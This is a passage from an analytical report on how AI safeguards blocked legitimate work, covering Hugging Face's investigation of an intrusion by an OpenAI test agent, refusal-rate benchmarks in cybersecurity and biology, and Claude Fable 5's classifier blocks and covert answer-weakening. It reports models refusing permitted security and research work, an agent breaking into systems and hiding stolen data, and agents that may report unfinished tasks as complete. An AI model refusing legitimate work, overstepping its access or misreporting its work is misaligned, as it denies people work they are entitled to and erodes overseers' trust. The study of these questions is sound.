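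Noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that, according to the timeline, the safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. That fits Anthropic's default block on exploit work. Noze also notes that no outside forensic firm has confirmed the report. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* reports that Anthropic didn't immediately answer when reporters asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work. The evidence for the block is therefore Hugging Face's own account, though that account is technically detailed and published under its staff's names.

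### How much the block cost

Nobody has published a measurement of how long the block delayed the investigation. The figures of hours and days compare AI-assisted analysis with the usual way of working. Measuring the block's effect would require comparing GLM-5.2's work with what Claude would have done on the same log, and counting the time the team spent on failed requests and setting up the replacement.

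The block can't have delayed Hugging Face's first analysis of the log by more than three or four days. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and by then its team had tried the hosted models, switched to GLM-5.2 and finished that analysis. If the whole analysis took hours, the delay may well have been hours too, but that is a guess.

The block also probably did not affect how long the intruder stayed inside. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the later timeline, attributes lost response time to a missed alert. Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the signs of an attack but failed to rate them as critical and page the staff on call. Once people got involved, they shut down the component through which the agent had entered and cut its network access. According to Hugging Face,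 GLM-5.2 was used for the forensic work. CNA's headline about a Chinese AI "stopping" the agent therefore gives the model too much credit, and probably makes the refusals look more dangerous than they were.

The quality of the replacement model matters as well as the delay. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, that put GLM-5.2's cyber ability between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released those models four to seven months earlier. That level of ability was evidently good enough for this investigation. According to ZenML, GLM-5.2 helped the team work out how the agent had split, scrambled and compressed its data, and recover the key. With the key, the team found about four times as many stolen secrets as a simple scan of the logs had. Fable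 might have been faster or found more, but there is no Fable run on this log to compare.

A block would have delayed most other victims more. Hugging Face has the hardware to run a large model and staff who do so for a living, while a hospital or a town council with the same log might have had to read it by hand. For them, the comparison between hours and days would better estimate the time lost to a block, because the alternative to Claude would have been manual work.

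This is good evidence that withholding dual-use knowledge hinders security work, because the task was legitimate and urgent, the users were experts, and the company recorded what it tried and what it did instead. On July 21, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its program for vetted security users, which would make little sense if OpenAI's models lacked the relevant knowledge.

The case provides almost no evidence about removal. If Anthropic had filtered attack techniques out of Fable's training data and put no classifier in front of it, the requests would have gone through. Much of the work was ordinary programming and system administration, such as undoing compression or tracing which account used which credential. The log would have supplied many of the attacker's commands, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts given in the prompt. So a filtered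 Fable might have done most of the job.

It might also have mistaken a decoy for the real thing, or failed to notice that a block of scrambled text was worth decoding. The responders could then have produced a tidy timeline but identified only a quarter of the stolen secrets, with no error message to prompt them to try another model. The outcome would have depended on what the filter removed and how well the model could reason without it, and the Hugging Face case provides no information about either.

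Hugging Face also had GLM-5.2 as a substitute only because another developer had left the knowledge in its model and published the parameters. If one company removes attack knowledge, its customers can switch models as Hugging Face did, provided they realize they need to, but they would have no substitute if every developer removed it. The loss would be far larger in the second case, but a single complaint about one company's safeguards isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

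### A sample that doesn't depend on complaints

Hugging Face's experience could be typical of security work or a rare accident. Finding out requires a set of requests that weren't chosen because someone complained about them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and uses a sample close to this. It examines 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

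The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. A program searched each response for phrases typical of refusals. The study counts outright refusals, deflections and answers too generic to be useful together.

| Conversations | Share counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
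| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Prompt contains attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Prompt contains none | 11.2% |

On these figures, about one request in eight (12.2%) failed, and prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" failed 2.72 times as often as the rest. In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says the rate would rise if degraded answers were counted, but the paper's figure already includes them.

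To check the 12.2% figure, three of the researchers labeled 200 responses by hand. The program had classified half of them as refusals, the researchers classified 35% as refusals, and their labels matched on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 responses the program flagged were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds.

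A random sample from data with a 12% refusal rate would almost never be half refusals, so flagged responses must have been heavily overrepresented in the check. If the same error rates hold across the full set, about 190 of the 291 flagged responses were real refusals, and the program missed about 105 among the 2,099 it passed, for a total of 294, or 12.3%. The headline figure may therefore be about right because the two kinds of error cancel out, but this estimate rests on only five missed refusals and could easily be off by several percentage points.

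The figures for particular tasks are less reliable. The program's search patterns include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for." A helpful answer about malware is likely to contain the first phrase, and a good answer about hardening a system (closing off the ways into it) may warn that an open port could be used for an attack. The 34.3% and 43.8% may therefore include a fair number of helpful answers. The ratio of 2.72 may have the same problem, since responses to prompts about exploits are likely to include warnings. The written results also omit the number of prompts in each category, and 7 refusals out of 16 would produce 43.8%.

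The sizes of some other groups can be calculated from the percentages. If a share *x* of the prompts contained attack vocabulary, then 30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) = 12.2, which makes *x* about 5%, or about 120 prompts. Group size matters most for the study's oddest finding, that telling a model about one's authorization seemed to make refusals more likely. Prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) had a refusal rate of 21.8%, against 11.6% for the others. The rate reached 50% for prompts that also contained attack vocabulary, but by the same arithmetic there were only about ten of those.

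To test whether the authorization phrases caused refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts without them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, although the rewriting sometimes changed more than the authorization phrase. In the published example, a student preparing for a competition tryout asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The model refused the original prompt and answered the rewritten one in full.

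That exchange shows that Llama had the knowledge, because the same model supplied it a moment later. It also casts some doubt on the paper's premise that every prompt was defensive. The student may have had every right to build a password-guessing tool for a competition, but it is an attacker's tool, and a developer could reasonably decide to refuse it to people it can't identify. According to CNA, attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting their requests as legitimate defense work, so it isn't necessarily a mistake for a model to give little weight to a stranger's claim of authorization.

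The study also bears on Suiche's suspicion about keywords. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored each by the chance that it would rank a refused prompt above an accepted one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier given only attack vocabulary and authorization phrases scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. In these models, individual words explained little of the refusals, which depended on how closely the whole request resembled something harmful. Fable's blocks come from a separate and much newer system, so Suiche could still be right about them.

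In their methods section, the researchers describe a plan to measure the harm from refusals by correlating each team's refusal rate with its competition score. This would have been a first estimate of how much refusals hurt defenders' results, but the paper doesn't report what the comparison found.

### Why log analysis got through in the competition

Log analysis is the only task in the table with no refusals, yet refusals blocked Hugging Face's responders when they tried it. Much of this contradiction comes from how the study sorted its prompts. A program checked each prompt against eight lists of terms in a fixed order, with log analysis last, and assigned it to the first category that matched. A request to search a log for signs of a breach would count as incident response, and one that mentioned malware or an exploit would count as malware analysis or vulnerability assessment. The word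 "password" was enough to put a prompt under credential management. The log-analysis category therefore held only the log questions that mentioned none of these things, so it is not very surprising that the models answered them. Hugging Face's log was full of exploit code and stolen credentials, so the study would have put a request to analyze it in one of the categories with refusals.

The amount of material probably mattered too. A student's single question can be refused only once, while Hugging Face's agents submitted thousands of events. If they had sent 17,000 events in 34 batches of 500, and each batch had an independent 12.2% chance of being refused, all 34 would have gone through only about 1% of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, since one kind of payload may trigger the safeguard wherever it appears. Still, a modest refusal rate on single questions can mean frequent interruptions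 on a long job. A person can rephrase a refused question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may fail without anyone noticing and report the task as complete.

Anthropic also put stricter cyber blocks on its 2026 models because those models were much better at hacking than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We can't tell from the competition data how often Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse the same students. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with current models, though it would be fairly cheap.

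### The "safety penalty"

David Bianco, of Cisco's security research group Talos, built a broader argument on both cases. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the friction that arises when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of security work. He argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. When frontier models were far ahead, their advantage was enough to justify this friction for defenders. Now that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, Bianco thinks defenders increasingly get nothing in return for it, and he advises security teams to keep a model whose limits they control.

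Bianco overstates the Hugging Face case a little. He writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 "delayed their response," which is plausible but goes beyond the company's disclosure. The case is also a poor example of the imbalance between attackers and defenders, because the intrusion came from OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers for the test, and one of the models was an internal prototype that no criminal could have rented. Hugging Face had first supposed that the intruder was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Bianco's better example is the state-sponsored hackers who, he says, moved to models on their own machines after frontier providers banned them.

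The case for withholding depends on whether Bianco is right that the gap is shrinking. If attackers can download a model as good as the one behind the safeguards, blocking defenders gains nothing. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the Opus line, which supports his claim. But Epoch AI describes Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as an apparent break in the trend, and says it is hard to know how long open-weight models will take to catch up with them. It also judges that these models have so far mostly helped security, probably because access is restricted, and points to the large increase in serious vulnerabilities disclosed and patched. On that reading, withholding has kept the best tools from attackers while vetted defenders used them, but much of the burden fell on legitimate defenders who had not yet been vetted, such as Hugging Face's responders.

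Faster vetting would shrink that group without giving attackers anything. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, made a similar argument in CNA's report, calling for controlled access instead of one refusal policy for everyone. Faster vetting would do less for the verified researchers in TechCrunch's July report, who had access and still got different answers on different days.

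Bianco also recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse. If they recorded how long each refusal delayed them and how they finished the task, other investigators would have a measure of the time lost, which Hugging Face's account does not give.

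## Biologists and physicians blocked by Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its biology safeguards covered almost all of biology, so they blocked people who had no reason to think their questions were dangerous. By the next evening, the press had reported Derya Unutmaz's complaint about the word "cancer", and journalists were getting similar results from questions a schoolchild might ask.

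Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on June 10, the question "What is protein?" caused the system to switch to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a similar test in which basic questions about cancer also went to a less capable model. These tests support Unutmaz's report better than more posts like his would, though they don't show that one word was the trigger. Anthropic was blocking so much biology that a question about asthma would probably have gone to a weaker model too.

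Mike Famulare's complaint is harder to explain. Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report on the Claude Code tracker. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes him as saying that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" He checked that session for obvious causes and found that it held no project code and that Claude had used no tools and read no files.

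Famulare's greeting had nothing to do with biology, so either the classifier was faulty or something else triggered it. Anthropic says its checks also cover stored memory, and a disease modeler's stored memory might well mention pathogens. An anonymous biologist in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* similarly suspected that a history of interest in biology could be enough to get every query refused. Nobody has confirmed this, although Famulare could have tested it by saying hello from a new account. If this is right, the safeguards also blocked biologists' work that was unrelated to biology, and a complaint that quotes only the prompt leaves out the cause of the refusal.

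Famulare also called the switch silent, but Fortune said the biology redirects came with a visible notice. Claude Code may have displayed the notice differently or not at all.

Professional evaluators ran into the same blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or routed to Opus 4.8. According to the article, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Because these organizations were trying to measure the model, their experience is less subject to selection bias than a count of complaints.

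### How "less than five percent" can include nearly every biologist

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom weren't asking about biology, so it is consistent with a scientist being blocked even when saying hello.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people hold 100,000 sessions with Fable 5 in a day and biologists account for 2,000 of them. If the safeguards trigger in 90% of the biologists' sessions (1,800) and 2% of the other 98,000 (1,960), they trigger in 3,760 sessions, or about 3.8% of the total. Anthropic's statement would then be true even though nine out of ten biologists' sessions were blocked. The average would stay below 5% even if the safeguards blocked every biologist's session.

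Counting by session also understates how many people are eventually blocked. Someone who holds 20 sessions in a month, each with an independent 4% chance of triggering the safeguards, has a 56% chance of at least one interruption. The true share of users is probably lower, because the same people tend to trigger the safeguards repeatedly.

The 5% figure includes correct triggers and covers all the safeguards, including those for cybersecurity and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic published it on the day of release, so it must come from testing or other traffic, not from the public's use of Fable 5.

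In *It blocked us at 'hello'*, The Register reported that it was unclear whether the false positive rate was above or below 5%, because Anthropic had not immediately replied to its request to quantify the refusals. As a share of sessions, the rate can't be above 5% if Anthropic's figure for how often the safeguards trigger is right, because every false positive is also a trigger. Biologists would want to know what share of legitimate biology requests the safeguards blocked, a question Anthropic more or less answered in August.

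### A withdrawal that had nothing to do with biology

Before then, Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. The suspension lasted from June 12 to July 1, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to a notice to Claude that Willison (2026) reproduces. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, and Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that the company responded by disabling both for everyone.

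PBS traced the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that researchers had found a way through Fable 5's guardrails, posing a cybersecurity risk. Biology doesn't seem to have been a factor. The gap in access still affects complaint counts, since few people would report a biology block on a model they couldn't use, so a fall in such reports in late June would not be evidence about the classifier.

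### What Anthropic said in August, and what it confirms

Anthropic wrote in its August 7 account of the deliberate launch block that it had expected to frustrate legitimate users, but that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. In June, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative." Anthropic took this attitude before Fable 5, too. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, as accepting "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution."

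Anthropic blocks so widely because useful and harmful biology often involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions could describe a dangerous task as research of this sort, and a classifier that processes only the request would have trouble telling the difference.

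Anthropic then rewrote its rules for training the classifier, describing benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. This led to the 85% drop in biology fallbacks in the company's own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Opus 5 answered those requests instead. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

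The announcement establishes that biologists were normally blocked, which the complaints alone couldn't show. It is also good evidence that the classifier caused the blocks, because it describes changes to the classifier and none to Fable 5 itself. If a question about a lab result fell back to Opus in July and Fable 5 answered it later in August, the model almost certainly had the knowledge all along. The same is true of the question about protein, which went from blocked to answered within days.

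The 85% figure, like the 5% figure, needs careful reading. Suppose there were 100 biology fallbacks before the update, 85 on homework and health questions and 15 on virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the new classifier lets through all of the first group and none of the second, fallbacks drop by 85% and a virologist notices no improvement. Anthropic hasn't said how the remaining fallbacks divide by topic, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the test.

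Fable 5's knowledge of advanced biology is also less well established than its knowledge of protein or lab results. The anonymous biologist complained that outsiders can't inspect the evaluations behind Anthropic's claims about biological risk. They looked at BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic makes available to applicants, and reported several errors, including a question about a "human organ" whose data appeared to contain mouse genes. The biologist concedes that some of these criticisms may be mistaken. The post also carries advertising from Mechanize, an AI company whose essays it quotes at length. The biologist's complaints suggest that the evidence for Fable 5's expertise comes mostly from Anthropic, which sells the model, not that Fable 5 was ignorant of biology.

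Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* provides some indirect support. It reports results the company got with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while it was blocking life science research in the most capable model it offered customers. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so it probably had some of this ability, though it is unclear how much of the work Opus did.

In September, when it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a program developed with the US government to give scientists the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The inclusion of Opus and Sonnet suggests that the ordinary versions of those models block some biology too. If so, Opus may also block a question that Fable 5 passes to it, leaving the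 scientist with no answer.

### False positives and intended blocks

In June, a student blocked on cell division (a false positive) would have seen the same notice as a virologist blocked on viral replication (an intended block), and both could have written the same angry post. Anthropic blurs the difference a little by saying it knew the launch settings would produce many "false positives," a term that makes a deliberate decision sound like a software fault.

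The August update roughly separates two kinds of complaint. Those that the new classifier resolved were probably false positives, and those that remain are mostly about policy. The same person can have both kinds. Unutmaz, for example, should now usually get an answer from Fable 5 to a general question about cancer, but he should expect a fallback if he asks it to help design a molecule for his research.

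OpenAI's customers have similar trouble telling mistaken blocks from intended ones. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan reports a block on a question about whether acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus replicates. The virologist blames a crude filter that reacts to the words "virus" and "replication". That may be right, but a company that restricts virology might also have meant to block the question. Another contributor to the thread couldn't get a finished manuscript proofread, which looks more like a false positive, unless the manuscript described restricted work.

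If the block was intended, the virologist would need vetted access. Several people in the thread say they can't get that from OpenAI because they pay for personal accounts and their universities have no institutional one. A doctoral student in immunology, who estimates the loss at half of their work, proposed a yearly check of identity documents, transcripts and publications. How much an intended block affects scientists therefore depends partly on who employs them, which has little to do with how dangerous their questions are. However, readers can't check these people's credentials or prompts.

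The intended blocks are more useful than the false positives for estimating what would be lost by removing dual-use knowledge. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are roughly where a developer worried about weapons would look for text to remove, although a careful filter could take out much less than all three. Nobody would deliberately filter out the meaning of "protein", but a careless filter could remove harmless biology near its target, as the keyword list in O'Brien and colleagues' study did. The false positives are still somewhat relevant because they resemble the damage a bad filter would do.

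### Clinical questions

At launch, the safeguard against bioweapons evidently affected physicians too, even though they mostly ask about patients rather than experiments. Reece (2026) quotes a post on X by Salvatore Sanfilippo, who objected to filters so sensitive that "even medical questions are often blocked." In August, Anthropic promised far fewer fallbacks on interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms, and more help for healthcare professionals with clinical tasks, which suggests that the launch settings had been blocking such questions.

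Sanfilippo is a programmer, however, and Unutmaz and Famulare wrote as researchers. No practicing physician seems to have published, under their own name, a clinical question that Fable 5 wouldn't answer. This is only weak evidence that few physicians were blocked, because a doctor can't easily post a prompt that describes a patient, and may have medical software or a colleague to turn to. But without such an example, the claim of harm to clinical work rests on the company's description and on accounts from people outside the clinic.

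The loss would vary greatly. If a physician asked in June what a raised ferritin level might mean, Opus 4.8 would probably have given an adequate answer, and the physician would have lost only a few seconds. For a patient with a rare combination of symptoms, a better model might suggest a diagnosis that Opus misses. Anthropic has not published a comparison of the two models' answers to blocked questions. It could make one by sampling the medical questions its classifier caught, having both models answer them, and asking physicians to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

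Some clinical questions also fall within the areas that remain blocked, such as an emergency physician's question about treating pesticide poisoning, which involves toxicology, or a specialist's question about which antiviral drug to use, which involves virology. Anthropic announced that it was easing restrictions on clinical tasks and keeping those on toxicology and virology, but did not explain how it would handle questions that involve both. If these are still blocked, the update may have helped least with some of the most urgent clinical questions.

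### The CDC and the hantavirus outbreak

A more serious claim is that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends attributes the claim to a Wall Street Journal investigation into how chatbots handle dangerous biology, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to July 25. Digital Trends gives the claim one sentence and doesn't mention which model the researchers used, what they asked it to do, or how long the restrictions delayed them.

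The dates make it doubtful that Fable 5 was the model that blocked the CDC's researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that the hantavirus was first identified on May 2, in a case linked to a cruise ship that had sailed from Argentina, and that the World Health Organization was calling it an outbreak by the following Monday. Fable 5 came out more than five weeks later and then spent most of June offline. Unless the researchers were blocked late in the outbreak, they were using an older Claude model, and the incident is evidence about Anthropic's biology policy in general.

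A user in the forum thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* described something similar in May. Claude answered questions about the virus but flagged the chat as soon as the user asked about developing a vaccine. This makes the CDC report more plausible. It also suggests that naming the virus wasn't enough to trigger the safeguard, and that the user's purpose mattered.

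Fortune describes the WHO as leading the international response, so even if the report is accurate, a delay at the CDC wouldn't necessarily have slowed the effort to contain the virus. But the CDC had its own reasons to hurry, since about two dozen Americans had been on the ship and about seven of them had left it in April. If the block did cause a delay, vetted access for CDC staff would have been the obvious fix.

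### A complaint about something that hadn't happened

In early November 2025, people posted on social media that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI had just updated its usage policies, which prohibited using its services for tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional was involved. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, wrote on X that the model's behavior had not changed and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information.

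People had mistaken a rule about how customers may use ChatGPT for a description of what the model would do. Anyone could have checked by asking it a medical question. Business Insider and Understanding AI ran roughly the same check on Fable 5, and their results supported the complaint.

### Three benchmarks of biology refusals

Journalists' tests show that blocks occurred, but they included too few questions to show how often. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure the frequency better because specialists wrote the requests instead of drawing them from complaints.

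*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in sets of three that share a task but differ in target. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR (a human protein), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin made by *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers call these three levels benign, borderline and dual-use. They assign each target to a level by its official classification, so a protein from an organism on the US list of select agents always counts as dual-use. In May 2026 they ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, and three other language models judged whether each response was a refusal.

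| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

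Strict refusals, which exclude answers that help but hedge, ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 scores highest, with 81.7% minus 3.0%, or 0.787 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kimi K2.6 scores only 0.038 despite its high refusal rate, because it refuses nearly everything. Opus 4.7 scores 0.234, down from 0.667 for Opus 4.6, because it refused many more benign prompts and there were no more dual-use prompts left to refuse.

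These results predate Fable 5, so they can't confirm the complaints about it. But they show that biologists were already getting frequent refusals from Anthropic's models, including the Opus line to which Fable 5 later passed their questions. They are also relevant to the CDC report. Laboratories generally grow hantaviruses at biosafety level 3, which would put a hantavirus protein in the borderline group. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 refused over 90% of prompts in that group, but Anthropic's models refused only 35% of the borderline prompts that asked for data-analysis scripts. Whether the CDC's researchers would have been refused therefore depends heavily on the kind of help they wanted.

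LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark of longer tasks for AI agents. It has 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented scenarios that look like research but conceal a hazard. The 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it refused 7% to 74% of the routine analyses and 1% to 62% of the scenarios with hidden hazards. The Opus models refused most often in both groups.

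Nearly every combination refused the legitimate work more often than the concealed threats. A filter that reads surface text was bound to do badly, because the specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine ones were full of terms like "pathogen." The comparison is a fair test of whether safeguards can catch a careful attacker, but it can't show that they would do worse than chance on the requests people usually send.

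SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* is much more encouraging. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone, refuse 149 for everyone except verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144. Almost every model answered almost all of those 144, and the lowest score was 75%. The wrongful refusals were mostly on questions close to the dangerous material. SecureBio concludes that over-refusal of legitimate science is, for now, a problem with a minority of models.

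The disagreement is smaller than it looks. BioTIER's benign prompts are biology questions that anyone may ask, whereas the prompts in RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal are research tasks. A model can explain how enzymes work and still refuse to design one. SecureBio also counts refusals of dual-use research questions from the general public as correct, so refusing a virologist without verified access would count as a success for the safeguards. Its results include models from as far back as 2022, many of which refuse very little.

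RefusalBench's "benign" label needs a similar warning. Designing a molecule that binds to a human protein is ordinary drug research, but Anthropic deliberately kept molecular design blocked on Fable 5 even after August. If it had a similar policy for Opus 4.7 in May, many of the refusals in the 76.6% were intended, though the researchers still didn't get an answer. The organizations behind these benchmarks also have their own perspectives. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, LatchBio sells software to biologists, and SecureBio works to prevent pandemics. LatchBio quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware as saying that his "daily experience is one of frustration," and he also helped create LatchBio's benchmark.

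### Why the spread points to policy

Missing knowledge probably didn't cause most of these refusals. If it had, the weakest models should refuse most, but in RefusalBench, Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, has the lowest refusal rate, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are near the top. Opus 4.7 also refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt changed in the other direction. A newer and generally better model is very unlikely to have lost the knowledge needed to work with human proteins.

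The reasons given for the refusals fit this as well. The researchers separated refusals in which the model said it couldn't do the task from those in which it cited a safety policy. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 (99.8%) fell under safety policy. That share may partly reflect the coding rule, because the researchers automatically gave this label to some responses blocked by a content filter, but a block by a filter outside the model is still withholding.

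LatchBio's results separate the filter from the model more directly. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could work on them, and the model refused another 4%, or about one in 15 of the tasks that got through. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% over three months without a new release, because Google had added blocks at the API. Its answers to benign prompts were unaffected.

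This is strong evidence that policy explains most of the difference between models, but missing knowledge could still explain some of it on particular subjects. If a developer had filtered out text about select agents, its model might answer questions about EGFR and refuse those about a bacterial toxin, because Rathi and Radford found that filtered models can learn to refuse questions on the missing subject. A policy would produce the same pattern. Weidener and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for a similar design method at each level, but a good answer about a toxin may still require facts about that toxin. When a request is blocked before the model reads it, we can't tell what the model would have written.

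Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave full answers to 98.3% of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, but the judges recorded only that it had complied, not whether its protein designs would work. A model with all the relevant biology removed could score as well as one that knew the subject, and even get a perfect score, if it invented a plausible protocol for every prompt.

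## Answers weakened without notice

A benchmark that records only whether a model answered would also not show that the developer had deliberately weakened the answer. For about two days in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 could give weakened answers to requests about developing frontier models, the most advanced AI models. According to iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the hidden safeguard covered requests about pretraining pipelines, distributed computing infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips.

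According to the system card passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model*, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", rather than hand the requests to another model. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which would let the developer answer some requests with a slightly altered version of the model.

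Weakening answers without notice was a form of withholding, but to the user it would have looked much more like removal than a refusal does, because no message explained why the answer was worse. Whether anyone noticed is therefore a small test of whether people would complain about removal.

### A protest about a paragraph

Goldman (2026) wrote in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the day after the release, that the backlash began just hours after the release, and traced it to the paragraph in the system card. Willison and Gizmodo also connect the protest to the card. None of the three mentions a user who had noticed weak answers before learning of the policy.

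The critics Goldman quotes objected to the policy itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked it with an imaginary reply in which the model says it is "becoming a bit dumb". Nobody in the article cites an answer that Fable 5 had weakened. Biologists who complained that same week could name what had been blocked, such as the word "cancer" or a greeting, because they had seen the block happen.

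Frequency probably explains part of that difference. Anthropic said the visible safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions and the hidden one roughly 0.03% of traffic. At the hidden safeguard's rate, someone who sent an ordinary mix of 1,000 requests a month would get a weakened answer less than once every three months, on average.

However, the weakened answers were concentrated among a few customers. iXBT reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard affected fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard must have weakened at least 30% of their requests to reach 0.03% of the total. AI developers probably send far more than the average customer, which would lower that share, but some of them may still have received many weakened answers. They had the expertise to notice, but they lacked time and experience of how well a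 new model should do this kind of work. Two days without a reported detection is therefore weak evidence that nobody would have noticed eventually.

The protest was a reaction to the disclosure, so its size doesn't show how much worse the answers were. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out of the card, the safeguard would have weakened the same answers, but there would probably have been no outcry that week. If it had published the paragraph and never switched the safeguard on, the outcry would have been about the same. People can still reasonably object to a secret policy before it has harmed them.

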